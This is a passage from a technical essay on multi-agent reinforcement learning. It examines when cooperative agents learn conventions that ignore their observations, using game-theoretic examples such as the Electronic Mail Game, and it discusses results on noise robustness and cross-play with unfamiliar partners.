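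Agents that always go left always match, and they find the lamp half the time, so they earn 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If each agent follows its own reading instead, the team earns 2 when both readings are right, 1 when both are wrong and 0 when they differ:

$$2q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 3q^2 - 2q + 1$$

This exceeds 1.5 only if $q$ is above $(2+\sqrt{10})/6 \approx 0.86$. At $q = 0.8$, following earns 1.32. The agents reach the lamp together 64% of the time instead of 50%, which gains them 0.14, but they match only 68% of the time instead of always, which loses them 0.32. Like the blind teams in the Prediction Game, the agents that always go left do well because each is easy to predict.

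A cleverer rule wouldn't help, because an agent with one left-or-right reading has only four deterministic rules: always go left, always go right, follow the reading, or do the opposite. At $q = 0.8$, no pairing of these rules scores more than 1.5, and randomizing between them only averages the pairings' scores.

Following the readings is worse than ignoring the lamp only because the two agents make their errors separately. If both agents saw the same reading, still correct 80% of the time, they could follow it, always match, and earn 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, which is more than they earn by ignoring the lamp.

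### Which rule a team would learn

At $q = 0.8$ both rules are equilibria, meaning that neither agent can raise the score by changing only its own rule.

This is easy to see for "always left". If the partner always goes left, going right earns 0 whatever the reading is, and going left earns at least 1.

For the other rule, suppose an agent reads "left" and its partner follows its own reading. The lamp is on the left with probability 0.8, so the two choices are worth

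$$\text{left: } 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 1 = 1.32$$

$$\text{right: } 0.8 \times 0.2 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 2 = 0.48$$

The agent should go left, and by symmetry it should go right after reading "right". For general $q$, the same comparison reduces to $(3q-1)(2q-1) > 0$, so following the sensors is an equilibrium whenever they are right more than half the time. When $q$ is between 0.5 and 0.86, though, the team earns less in this equilibrium than it would by ignoring the lamp.

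Training doesn't automatically find the better equilibrium. Suppose both agents begin by picking sides at random. After reading "left", an agent expects 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 from going left and 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 from going right. Both agents therefore start learning to follow their readings, and once they do, neither would gain by stopping alone. In this example, an unbiased start leads to the lower-scoring equilibrium, in which both agents follow their readings.

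Agents learn to ignore the lamp only if one of them already favors one side. If the partner goes left with probability $b$ regardless of its reading, an agent that reads "right" expects 1.2$b$ from going left and 1.8(1 − $b$) from going right, so going left is better once $b$ exceeds 0.6. For general $q$ the threshold is $(1+q)/3$, so worse sensors make it easier for an early, accidental preference to become a fixed habit.

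### The two rules after a change

The next table shows what happens to both teams from $q = 0.8$ when their rules stay fixed and one thing changes at a time. In the last row, one agent keeps its rule but has a new partner.

| Condition | Always left | Follow own reading |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 1.5 | 1.32 |
| $q$ falls to 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| The lamp is on the right 90% of the time | 1.1 | 1.32 |
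| A match on the wrong side pays 0 | 1.0 | 1.28 |
| The partner always goes right | 0 | 0.9 |

The example reproduces the whole pattern that Tessera and colleagues suggested. Worse sensors don't change the fixed rule's score but reduce the attentive team's by a third, while the other three changes put the attentive team ahead. This proves that the pattern is possible with a shared reward and very simple agents, but not how common it is, since different payoffs would give different numbers.

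The fixed team's losses also vary a good deal. When the lamp moves to the right, the team's score falls by only about a quarter. The attentive team doesn't really adapt either. Its rule uses each reading but can't account for where the lamp usually is, so the team keeps earning 1.32, while a team that always went right would earn 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

With a new partner, the better policy depends on what the partner does. If the partner always goes left, the fixed rule earns 1.5, while following the readings earns 0.9. If half of training runs settle on "always left" and the rest on "always right", agents from separate runs match half the time and average 0.75 in cross-play. Agents that follow their readings would earn 1.32 with each other, whichever run they came from.

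### The electronic mail game

The lamp agents split up because neither knows what the other has seen. Letting them exchange messages can bring the same problem back in another form.

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two players who face one of two coordination games, but only one of them learns which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* calls them Lizzi and Joanna. Each chooses A or B. They succeed if both choose A in the ordinary state, which has probability 0.51, or both choose B in the special state, which has probability 0.49. Suppose each player gets 2 if they succeed and 0 if both choose the wrong action. If only one chooses B, that player loses 4 and the other gets 0.

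Lizzi learns the state. If it is special, her computer sends a message to Joanna's, which automatically sends a confirmation. Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message fails to arrive with a small probability, say 0.01, so the exchange eventually stops. Each player then sees how many messages her own computer sent.

After a long exchange, both know that the state is special, both know that the other knows, and so on for many levels. One would expect them to choose B. But there is only one equilibrium in which Lizzi chooses A in the ordinary state, and in it both players choose A however many messages they have exchanged. The reasoning builds up from the shortest exchange:

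1. If the state is ordinary, Lizzi sends nothing and chooses A.
2. If Joanna has received nothing, either the state is ordinary (probability 0.51) or it is special and the message failed (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). The ordinary state is about 99% likely, and Lizzi chooses A there, so Joanna chooses A.
3. Suppose Lizzi has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either her message failed (0.01) or it arrived and the confirmation failed (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). Her message is therefore slightly more likely than not to have failed, with probability 0.01 / 0.0199 ≈ 0.503, and in that case Joanna chooses A. Choosing B would earn Lizzi at most 0.497 × 2 − 0.503 × 4 ≈ −1.0. Choosing A earns 0, so she chooses A.
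4. Suppose Joanna has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. By the same arithmetic, her confirmation probably failed. Lizzi is then in the position described in step 3 and chooses A, so Joanna does too.

The last two steps repeat for exchanges of any length. Each player ends up with an average of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. They would earn nearly twice as much if Lizzi chose B whenever the state was special and Joanna chose B whenever at least one message arrived. Lizzi would then average about 1.97 and Joanna about 1.99, but this plan isn't an equilibrium, because Lizzi would do better to switch to A when no confirmation comes.

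### What counts as almost common knowledge

The main reply to Rubinstein is that the players were never close to common knowledge in the sense that matters for coordination. They have many levels of knowledge, but each thinks the next level up has only about an even chance of holding. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a different measure in 1989. An event is common $p$-belief if both players give it probability at least $p$, both give probability at least $p$ to the event that both do so, and so on without end. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) credits them with establishing that this is the natural notion for judging whether an equilibrium survives when payoffs are not common knowledge.

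Morris gives two examples that bear on ignoring observations. A random number $n$ takes the values 0, 1, 2 and so on with probability $\delta(1-\delta)^n$, where $\delta = 0.01$. The event of interest is that $n$ isn't 0. If the players learn nothing, both are 99% sure of the event, each is certain that the other is 99% sure, and the event is common 0.99-belief.

Each player then gets some private information about the number. The first learns which of the sets {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on contains it, and the second learns which of {0, 1}, {2, 3} and so on does. If the number is 1, the first player knows that the event has happened, but the second thinks 0 slightly more likely than 1. If the number is 2, both know that the event has happened, but the first thinks 1 slightly more likely than 2 and so doubts that the second believes it. Each higher number adds another level of beliefs about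 beliefs before the doubt appears. The event is therefore never common $p$-belief for any $p$ of at least one half.

Each player now has better information about the number, but the two have lost a belief they shared when both were ignorant. Morris also defines a weaker notion for events that would be common $p$-belief if the players ignored some of what they know. Similarly, the lamp agents can be certain about each other if they disregard their readings, although they then know less about the lamp.

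This diagnosis suggests that a different way of communicating should work, even though a thousand automatic confirmations were not enough. With the payoffs above, choosing B in the special state is worthwhile for a player who thinks her partner will choose B with probability at least 2/3, since 2 × 2/3 − 4 × 1/3 = 0. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* introduces a mediator who informs both players symmetrically, and finds that they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. For instance, the mediator might send each player one message in the special state, with each message failing with probability 0.01. A player who receives hers is 99% sure that her partner's arrived too. If her partner chooses B on receiving it, choosing B earns her 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94 on average, so one message each is enough.

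Leaving out the confirmations can have the same effect. Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, made messages voluntary and costly and found several equilibria, including one where the players ignore messages and another where they send a single message and coordinate whenever it arrives. If Lizzi doesn't expect a confirmation, she learns nothing from silence and can stay 99% confident that her message got through. The matter isn't entirely settled, because Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, showed that Rubinstein's result holds with more realistic timing and more than two players, and argued that it may also hold when players choose strategically whether to communicate.

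Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, objects to a different part of the argument, the assumption that the players commonly believe each other to be rational. He considers a closely related puzzle in which two generals must attack together, and shows that without this assumption, rational generals can attack without commonly believing that they will. This is possible even if they believe in each other's rationality to any finite number of levels. He also points to laboratory studies in which many people choose the risky action after finitely many messages. Neural networks trained by trial and error need not have any beliefs about rationality, so the argument alone is not enough to predict what they will learn.

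### The same game with a shared reward

A more basic difference for cooperative agents is who bears the loss. In Rubinstein's game, the player who chooses B alone bears all of it. A Dec-POMDP has one reward for the whole team, so both agents would lose 4.

That changes the third step of the argument. Suppose Joanna chooses B whenever a message arrives, and Lizzi has sent one message without getting a confirmation. If Lizzi chooses B, she still expects about −1.0. But if she switches to A, Joanna may have received the message and chosen B alone. Lizzi now gets −4 in that case too, so she expects 0.497 × (−4) ≈ −2.0. Choosing B is therefore better, and the chain of reasoning stops there. The plan that uses the messages is now an equilibrium, and it earns the team about 1.97.

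When agents share a reward, then, a team can do better by using unreliable messages than by ignoring them. Always choosing A, which earns 1.02, is still an equilibrium, because an agent that tried B alone would lose the team 4 whenever its partner stayed with A. A team that learned to always choose A early in training could keep doing so even though its messages almost always arrive.

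## Robustness to noisy or missing observations

A policy that ignores its observations chooses each action with the same probability whatever it sees. If $o$ is the true observation and $\tilde{o}$ a corrupted one, then

$$\pi^i(a \mid \tilde{o}) = \pi^i(a \mid o) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

The return $J(\pi)$ therefore stays the same whatever the size and kind of observation error, from slight noise to a dead sensor. The return of an open-loop policy is also unaffected, as long as the agent still knows the time step.

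The argument covers only errors in what agents sense, and only policies whose dependence on those readings is exactly zero.

### Errors in sensing and errors in movement

Sensor noise changes an agent's observations, whereas a slip or a shove changes its position. A fixed sequence of actions cannot correct for errors in position, and small errors add up.

Suppose a robot tries to stay on a line while a random disturbance $w_t$, with standard deviation $\sigma_w$, pushes it sideways at every step. If the robot ignores its sensor, the variance of its offset after $n$ steps is $n\sigma_w^2$. Now let it read its offset $x_t$ with an error $v_t$, of standard deviation $\sigma_v$, and move back by whatever it reads. The old offset cancels:

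$$x_{t+1} = x_t - (x_t + v_t) + w_t = w_t - v_t$$

The variance is now $\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_v^2$, however long the robot has been moving. Ignoring the sensor is better only while $n < 1 + \sigma_v^2/\sigma_w^2$. With disturbances of 1 cm and sensor errors of 5 cm, this holds for the first 25 steps. After 100 steps, the typical offset is 10 cm without the sensor and about 5 cm with it.

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, compared fixed rhythms with learned controllers on five simulated robots, each with a single controller. In the fixed version, joint $i$ follows a target angle that depends only on time:

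$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i$$

The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed for half of the cycle and at a different speed for the rest. A search over about a dozen numbers, such as the size and timing of each joint's swing, was enough to make the robots move.

Raffin and colleagues then corrupted one sensor reading by adding Gaussian noise or by fixing it at zero or five. The oscillators were unaffected because they don't use sensor readings, while the performance of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, deteriorated quickly. PPO and a simple random-search method held up best among the learned controllers but still lost performance. When the researchers instead pushed the robots in random directions about 50 times per episode, the oscillators lost performance too.

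Even these oscillators still depend on sensors. A low-level controller turns each target angle into a torque by comparing the target with the joint's actual angle and speed. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment, and they did not add noise to its inputs. In their example code for the swimming robot, an error of 0.1 radians in a measured angle would shift the motor command by 1, which is half its permitted range.

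In cooperative teams too, robustness to one kind of error may not carry over to another. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained teams to control robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids under undisturbed conditions, then disturbed the agents' observations, their actions or the environment, in 82,620 experiments overall. Scores under different observation errors tended to rise and fall together, but they predicted scores under action errors or a changed environment much less well. Li and colleagues call the three kinds of disturbance "uncorrelated", but their test shows only that correlations are lower between kinds than within a kind.

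Similarly, they found that a team may tolerate small sensor errors in every agent but still fail when one agent's sensor has a large error.

### The price of a flat line

A policy can be perfectly robust to noise and still be poor. The returns of Raffin and colleagues' controllers without any noise show how large the difference can be:

| Robot | SAC | Oscillators | Oscillators, three times the training budget |
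|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| Half-cheetah | 10,538 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker | 3,192 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

On the half-cheetah, SAC could lose three-quarters of its return because of noise and still earn a higher return than oscillators with the same training budget. Comparing only the percentage of return each method loses would hide this.

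The ranking reversed on a real, cat-sized four-legged robot. SAC's speed fell from 0.81 meters per second in simulation to 0.04 on the robot, while the oscillators' speed fell from 0.55 to 0.36. Raffin and colleagues attribute SAC's failure to jerky, high-frequency commands, so the oscillators' advantage may come more from their smooth motion than from not using sensors.

The same is true for a team in Dec-Tiger, a traditional test problem. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) describes two agents in front of two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Each agent loses 1 point when it listens, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. If both open the safe door they earn 20, if both open the tiger's door they lose 50, and if they open different doors they lose 100. With two steps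 to play, the best plan is to listen twice and never open a door, which scores −4.

That plan makes no use of what the agents hear, so its score is −4 at any level of noise. Compare it with a plan in which both listen once and then each opens the door away from the sound. If hearing is correct with probability $q$, the team expects

$$-2 + 20q^2 - 50(1-q)^2 - 200q(1-q)$$

This comes to −14.2 at 85% accuracy, 6.4 at 95% and 18 with perfect hearing. The plan that uses hearing is far more sensitive to noise, but it is better once hearing is correct more than about 90% of the time.

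### Agents that need little information

Most trained networks make some use of their observations. Low average dependence on them does not guarantee that a network will be only slightly vulnerable when observations are noisy or missing.

Suppose an agent passes 100 forks. At 99 of them, both branches are equally good, and it picks one at random. At the remaining fork, a sign shows which branch is safe, and taking the other ends the episode with zero return. The agent's choice has 1 bit of uncertainty at every fork, and its observation removes that uncertainty only at the fork with the sign, so OAR is 0.01. Yet an agent that cannot read the sign loses half its expected return.

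Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, trained single agents to get by on very little information. One network turns each state $s_t$ that the agent observes into an internal code $z_t$, and another predicts the next code from the current code and action. The agent then maximizes a modified reward:

$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t + \lambda\big[\log m(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) - \log \phi(z_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\big]$$

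Here $\phi$ is the probability of the code given what the agent sees, $m$ is its probability according to the prediction, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per bit. Information the agent could have predicted carries no penalty, so the agent learns to seek out predictable situations as well as to take in less information from its observations.

In a simulated driving task, the resulting policies overtook fewer cars and kept a longer distance from the car in front. They used few bits per observation on average, but used more when another car was within 15 meters, because that was when they needed the information and when an error would do the most harm.

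Eysenbach and colleagues randomly dropped observations from two simulated robots, varying the share from none to all. With every observation present, their policies did about as well as standard policies paired with a learned model of the world, and they outperformed them as more observations went missing. The agents acted on predictions but still used whatever observations arrived to correct them.

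On the ant robot, low-information policies also earned more reward when an adversary altered every observation, when the body became heavier and when friction fell. The last two results suggest that relying less on observations doesn't necessarily make a policy brittle to changed surroundings. Low-information policies often earned less reward on the original task, however, and Eysenbach and colleagues think this is probably unavoidable.

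They also proved a limit on how much such an agent can lose if it stops observing and relies on its predictions:

$$J_{\text{open-loop}} \ge J_{\text{reactive}} - R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$$

$C$ is the average information the agent takes in per episode, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. When $C$ is close to zero, the loss is too. But once $C$ reaches 2, the formula allows the agent to lose its entire return. A policy that uses 0.3 bits per observation, like one of the paper's walking robots, reaches that level within about ten steps. The theorem therefore supports the noise argument only for policies that take in almost no information over an episode, and the argument for other policies depends on the experiments.

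### Readings the network has never met

A network can also ignore every sensor reading from training and still react to an unusual one. Many networks are built from units that output zero below a threshold. For example, a unit might output $\max(0, x - 2)$ for a sensor reading $x$. While the reading stays between −1 and 1, the unit outputs zero, so measurements of ordinary play would show no dependence on the sensor. If the sensor jams at 5, the unit outputs 3 and may change the action.

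Li and colleagues suggest that this happens in cooperative teams. They found that "leaky" units, which let a weak signal through below the threshold, gave higher returns under disturbance than standard units. They attribute this partly to silent units that become active when inputs shift. But leaky units also raised returns without any disturbance, so the comparison does not isolate that cause.

SAC had trouble with the corrupted sensor for a different reason. The network relied on that sensor in ordinary use, although it didn't need to. The oscillators worked without the sensor, and SAC coped well when Raffin and colleagues trained it with noise on that one reading. They describe the sensor as uninformative, but the results show only that it was dispensable, since other readings may have carried the same information.

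Blind teams still earned non-trivial returns in the MaBrax tasks, so sighted teams there may likewise depend on sensors they could have done without.

### The noise test in two particle tasks

Tessera and colleagues tested the link between OAR and noise on two of the simple particle tasks. In Simple Reference, two moving agents each see the other's goal and can send messages through a channel of ten numbers. In Simple Spread, the agents have to cover different landmarks without sending messages. The agents in both tasks used feed-forward networks trained with IPPO.

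To each feature $x$ of an observation, the researchers added Gaussian noise in proportion to how much that feature normally varies:

$$\hat{x} = x + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0, (k\sigma_x)^2\big), \qquad 0 \le k \le 0.5$$

At the strongest setting, $k = 0.5$, the variance of the signal is $1/k^2 = 4$ times that of the noise. Returns fell more in Simple Spread, the task with the higher OAR. Tessera and colleagues reasonably describe this as consistent with their measure, but it is weak evidence for any stronger claim, because with only two tasks, an unrelated property has an even chance of ranking them in the same order as the drop in returns.

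Noise can also do more harm in one task than in another. An agent in Simple Reference might send one of ten symbols, each equally often, as a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. Each number would then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.3$, and the strongest noise has a standard deviation of 0.15. The noise would have to close a gap of 1 to confuse two symbols, and that gap is nearly five times the standard deviation of the difference between two noisy entries. An agent that relied completely on such messages would therefore still read almost all of them correctly. In Simple Spread, by contrast, agents steer by continuous positions, so any error can put them off target.

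The two teams also differed in how well they were trained for their tasks. Adding memory raised the median return by 6.5 points in Simple Reference and by 2.5 in Simple Spread. The two tasks may score returns on different scales, but the feed-forward team in Simple Reference clearly had room to improve, and a weaker team can have less return to lose when observations are noisy or missing. The Simple Reference team's learning rate was also a tenth of the Simple Spread team's.

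Most importantly for the claim about conventions, neither team appears to have followed a fixed script. The audit found influence over time in all three particle tasks, which an open-loop team would not show, so the test compares two teams that both respond to what happens around them. A better test would train many teams on one task, select those with unusually low OAR, and check whether their performance drops less than the others' when noise is added or observations are replaced with those from another episode.

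### Whether training with noise teaches agents to ignore or to filter

Teams trained on standard benchmarks often have no reason to do either. Phan and colleagues point out that observations in the original StarCraft benchmark contain no noise and that starting positions vary little, so they built a noisier version, MessySMAC.

When noise is present in training, an agent can discount a reading or combine it with others. Suppose it wants to estimate a quantity with variance $\sigma_x^2$ from the average of $n$ readings, each with an independent error of variance $\sigma_n^2$. The best linear estimate starts from the quantity's usual value and moves towards the average reading by a fraction

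$$\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_n^2/n}$$

For a single reading at the strongest noise in the particle tasks, the fraction is 0.8. If the noise has five times the standard deviation of the signal, the fraction drops to 1/26, or about 0.04, and the agent might as well ignore the reading. With 100 such readings, it returns to 0.8. Ignoring observations and filtering them therefore differ only in degree, and an agent with memory, or with access to its teammates' readings, has less reason to ignore its observations.

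A team needs matching actions as well as accurate observations, and partners who act on separate errors stop matching, as in the lamp example. Some training methods underestimate the resulting loss. Phan and colleagues give an example from Dec-Tiger in which the tiger is behind the right door and the two agents have heard it on different sides. A method that scores joint actions by the true state gives a value of 20 to both agents opening the left door. But the agents cannot know which door is safe, so opening the same door is worth −15 on average, while listening again is worth −2. Such a method can teach agents to act on observations they would do better to ignore.

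Raffin and colleagues conclude that SAC trained with a noisy sensor had learned to disregard that input, which is the clearest case of an agent learning to ignore an observation.

Agents that need an input may protect it instead of ignoring it. Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, trained a speaker to describe an image to a listener, which had to pick that image from a set of candidates. Each message had ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, and the channel replaced each symbol with an "unknown" marker with a fixed probability. The speaker could tell whether the listener had chosen correctly, but not which symbols had been replaced.

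The agents developed redundant messages, so that part of a message was enough to identify the image, and the resulting codes worked with and without noise. Messages were long enough for this redundancy because five symbols can form 20⁵ = 3.2 million different messages, more than enough for the data set's roughly one million images, which left the other five symbols free as a backup. The noise was also fairly easy to handle because the listener could see which symbols were missing. A channel that replaced one symbol with another, without marking the change, would be harder to deal with.

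This listener depends entirely on what it receives, but it is still robust to noise. Its code may be as arbitrary as Alice's light bulb signal. A signalling convention can therefore have the robustness that Tessera and colleagues associate with conventions that make little use of observations.

A third approach is to pool readings across the team. Li (2026), in *SIGMA*, groups agents with similar observations, averages their internal representations within each group and lets the groups exchange information. Li compared this method with QMIX, a standard algorithm for training teams, and HYGMA, which also groups agents. The table gives win rates in two StarCraft battles for different standard deviations of the noise:

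| Battle | Method | No noise | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | QMIX | 79.9% | 35.6% | 40.0% | 11.9% |
| | HYGMA | 96.9% | 88.8% | 83.1% | 0.3% |
| | SIGMA | 95.6% | 94.4% | 90.0% | 66.3% |
| 8 marines against 9 | QMIX | 83.1% | 82.3% | 65.9% | 16.3% |
| | HYGMA | 98.5% | 88.1% | 77.5% | 23.8% |
| | SIGMA | 97.2% | 95.0% | 91.9% | 94.4% |

Pooling partly cancels independent errors and gives the members of a group a common reading, which is what made following the lamp worthwhile. But it requires agents to share information while they act, which a standard Dec-POMDP does not provide for.

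The win rate of 94.4% under the strongest noise is surprisingly high. The benchmark normally scales its features to lie between −1 and 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 5 is much larger than the features themselves. Averaging over eight agents would reduce the standard deviation only to $5/\sqrt{8} \approx 1.8$. SIGMA also won slightly more often at a noise level of 5.0 than at 2.5, which would be odd if one fixed policy had been tested at both levels. Separate training at each level could explain this, and so could chance. Li shows learning curves under the strongest noise, but it is unclear whether the policies in the table were trained with it.

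There are several possible explanations. The agents may combine readings over time as well as across the group. They may also use the list of currently legal moves, which reveals which enemies are within range. Li kept this list free of noise, at least in a separate analysis of the agents' value estimates. Or the agents may have learned a routine that needs almost no observations, which is plausible because Ellis and colleagues' open-loop agents had already won battles in this benchmark. In Li's analysis, noise changed the agents' value estimates, so the networks still responded to their inputs to some extent. But a change in an estimate may not change the agent's action, let alone the result of the battle. Replacing the observations throughout the battle with ones from other episodes would show how much the win rate depends on what the agents observe.

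## What happens when a partner changes

Unlike a noisy sensor, a new partner leaves the agent's observations accurate, and they show what the partner is doing. An agent that uses them has a chance to adjust, but one that follows an observation-free convention keeps to its old routine, so its score depends on whether the new partner happens to fit that routine.

### The Prediction Game

Tessera and colleagues also tested this directly in the Prediction Game, where blind teams scored nearly as well as sighted ones. After training, they replaced two of the four agents in each team and measured how far the score fell.

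The four agents form a ring, and each has four actions to choose from. An agent has to guess the moves of all three others but sees only its two neighbors' previous ones, never those of the agent opposite. The shared reward is

$$R_t = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{a}_t^{-i} = \tilde{a}_t^{-i}\big]$$

where $\tilde{a}_t^{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions, $\hat{a}_t^{-i}$ for agent $i$'s guesses about them, and the bracket for whether the guesses are right. Tessera and colleagues don't state how long an episode lasts, but they call scores just below 10 near-optimal, which would fit ten steps worth at most 1 each. (The formula as printed adds up the agents' accuracies instead of averaging them. A perfect step would then be worth 4, and no whole number of steps would make 10.) On a scale from 0 to 10, random guessing scores 2.5, because each guess has one chance in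 four of being right.

Over 1,000 episodes, Tessera and colleagues found that agents trained together stuck to specific patterns, which their teammates only had to memorize. The mutual information between observations and actions was low compared with the stated maximum of 8 bits, which is enough to single out one of the 4⁴ = 256 combinations of an action and three guesses. An observation has only 4² = 16 possible values, so the mutual information could never exceed 4 bits, but low values are still what one would expect from agents that hardly use what they see.

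The two replacements follow a fixed cycle and do not learn. At step $t$, replacement $i$ takes the action

$$a^i(t) = \big(i + \lfloor t/k_i \rfloor + \phi_i\big) \bmod 4$$

Here agent $i$ holds each action for $k_i$ steps, and $\lfloor t/k_i \rfloor$ is the number of times it has switched to the next action. The offset $\phi_i$ is a random number from 0 to $k_i - 1$, redrawn for every episode. Agent 0 with $k = 3$ and $\phi = 1$ plays 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, and then starts again. Agent 2 with $k = 2$ and $\phi = 0$ plays 2, 2, 3, 3, 0, 0, 1, 1.

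Scores roughly halved for every type of agent. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the last column is a calculation added here for comparison:

| Agents | Original team | With two replacements | Expected if the other two don't react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 (4.41 to 5.20) | 4.99 |
| Feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 (3.26 to 4.81) | 4.86 |
| Blind recurrent | 8.94 | 4.57 (4.18 to 4.95) | 4.65 |
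| Blind feed-forward | 9.23 | 4.62 (4.25 to 4.99) | 4.74 |

The calculation assumes that the two remaining agents behave as they did in training and still predict each other equally well. Each guesses a replacement's action correctly about a quarter of the time, because the replacements take each action about a quarter of the time. For the recurrent agents this gives 10 × (0.997 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 3 ≈ 4.99. The calculation counts only the remaining agents' guesses. If the score also counted the replacements' guesses, all as wrong, the expected values would be half as large, and the blind agents could hardly have scored 4.6.

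Three of the four scores are close to the expected value, so the drop is about what one would predict for agents that don't react to their new partners. The sighted agents could see the replacements' actions and still did no better than the blind ones. The sighted feed-forward agents may have done worse, since their whole interval lies just below the expected value. Unfamiliar observations may have disturbed their actions and made them unable to predict each other, but one narrow miss in four comparisons could also be chance.

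An attentive agent could have earned much more. Suppose the replacements are the two agents from the examples, with $k = 3$ and $k = 2$. They sit opposite each other, so both remaining agents can see both of them:

| How an agent guesses a replacement's action | Right when $k = 3$ | Right when $k = 2$ | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the same action | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5.0 |
| Guess whatever it did last | 2/3 | 1/2 | 7.2 |
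| Count how long it has held the action | 1 | 1 | 10 |

These scores are calculated as if the remaining agents predict each other perfectly, and they exclude the first step, when there are no earlier actions to predict from. Tessera and colleagues put the chance of guessing a first action correctly at one in four. By their formula, the chance can be higher for an agent that knows its partner, because a replacement with $k = 2$ has only two possible first actions.

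A feed-forward agent can copy what it last saw, but counting requires memory. In the third stage, Tessera and colleagues trained agents from scratch alongside two fixed-cycle partners, and the results followed the same order. Recurrent agents learned to track the cycles, feed-forward agents did worse, and blind agents failed. The agents' actions had much higher mutual information with both their observations and their memory than before. The networks could therefore learn grounded policies, but these were not necessary when all the agents learned together.

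The third stage doesn't show that these agents would cope with a stranger, because they were scored with the same kind of partner they had trained with. The second stage also changes two things at once, because the new partner is both unfamiliar and harder to predict, even for an agent that pays attention, since it keeps switching actions and the old one never did. Using a replacement that always repeats one action, different from the old partner's, would isolate the effect of novelty. A neighbor that predicted whatever action it last saw would be right from the second step on, while one that ignored its observations would be wrong every time.

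### Self-play teams in OvercookedV2 and Yokai

In more complex games, the usual test is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) introduced six kitchens designed for this purpose. The game picks a recipe at random, and only an agent standing near an indicator can see it. The team gains 20 points for a correct dish and can lose 20 for a wrong one.

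The kitchens differ in how an agent might learn the recipe from a partner it has never met. Two of them ("Grounded Coordination") have a button that displays the recipe for a small penalty. Two others ("Test-Time") have no button, but the agents learn whether a delivery was correct and could work out a code as they go. The last two ("Demo Cook") offer neither, so the cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner puts in the pot.

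Gessler and colleagues trained ten teams by ordinary self-play and ran 500 episodes for each pairing. In the smaller Demo Cook kitchen, the average score fell from 172 in self-play to 36 in cross-play. In all four kitchens of the other two types, the cross-play average was below zero. The worst fall was from 145 to −81, a score equivalent to about four more wrong dishes than right ones per episode.

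These teams had been using their observations. A cook that disregarded every cue would guess the recipe correctly at most half the time, and so would average zero at best. Recordings of the games show agents that knew the recipe signaling it to their partners, for example by placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. With an unknown partner, the signal had no agreed meaning, and the pair either stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. This is the same failure as with Alice's light bulb, in a game that takes hundreds of moves.

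Yokai is a cooperative card game in which players sort face-down cards into groups of the same color. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, used a small version with nine cards in three colors. On each turn, a player looks at two cards in private, moves one card, and then either turns over a hint card or places one on the board. A hint card may show several colors, and players may even place it on a card of a color it does not show. Instead of taking a turn, a player can end the game. If the cards are sorted at that point, the team scores

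$$5 \times \text{unrevealed hints} + 2 \times \text{revealed but unplaced hints} + \text{correct hints} - \text{wrong hints}$$

Two players have four hint cards, so the theoretical maximum score is 20. A team that uses all four correctly and never ends early scores 4. If the cards are not sorted, the team gets nothing or a small penalty. A good team therefore stops as soon as both players' moves have revealed enough.

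Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained 12 teams with IPPO. To keep forgetfulness from affecting the results, they let agents go on seeing the color of any card they had already looked at. The percentages are averages over runs, so they do not multiply exactly:

| | Own partner | Partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Games ended early | 89% | 35% |
| Early endings that were correct | 92% | 50% |
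| Games ended early and won | 89% | 18% |

With strangers, agents stopped early less often, and when they did stop, they were wrong half the time. They scored 1.6, less than the 4 points they could have earned by using every hint correctly and never taking the risk. With three players, the average score fell from 7.8 to 0.2.

The agents' memory also seemed to hold less information about the cards when they played with an unfamiliar partner. Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the cards' colors from each network's memory. It was less accurate in games with unfamiliar partners, which suggests that the agents had learned less from their partners' moves. But the classifier had been trained only on games between usual partners, so its accuracy may also have dropped because the memory states were unlike those in its training data.

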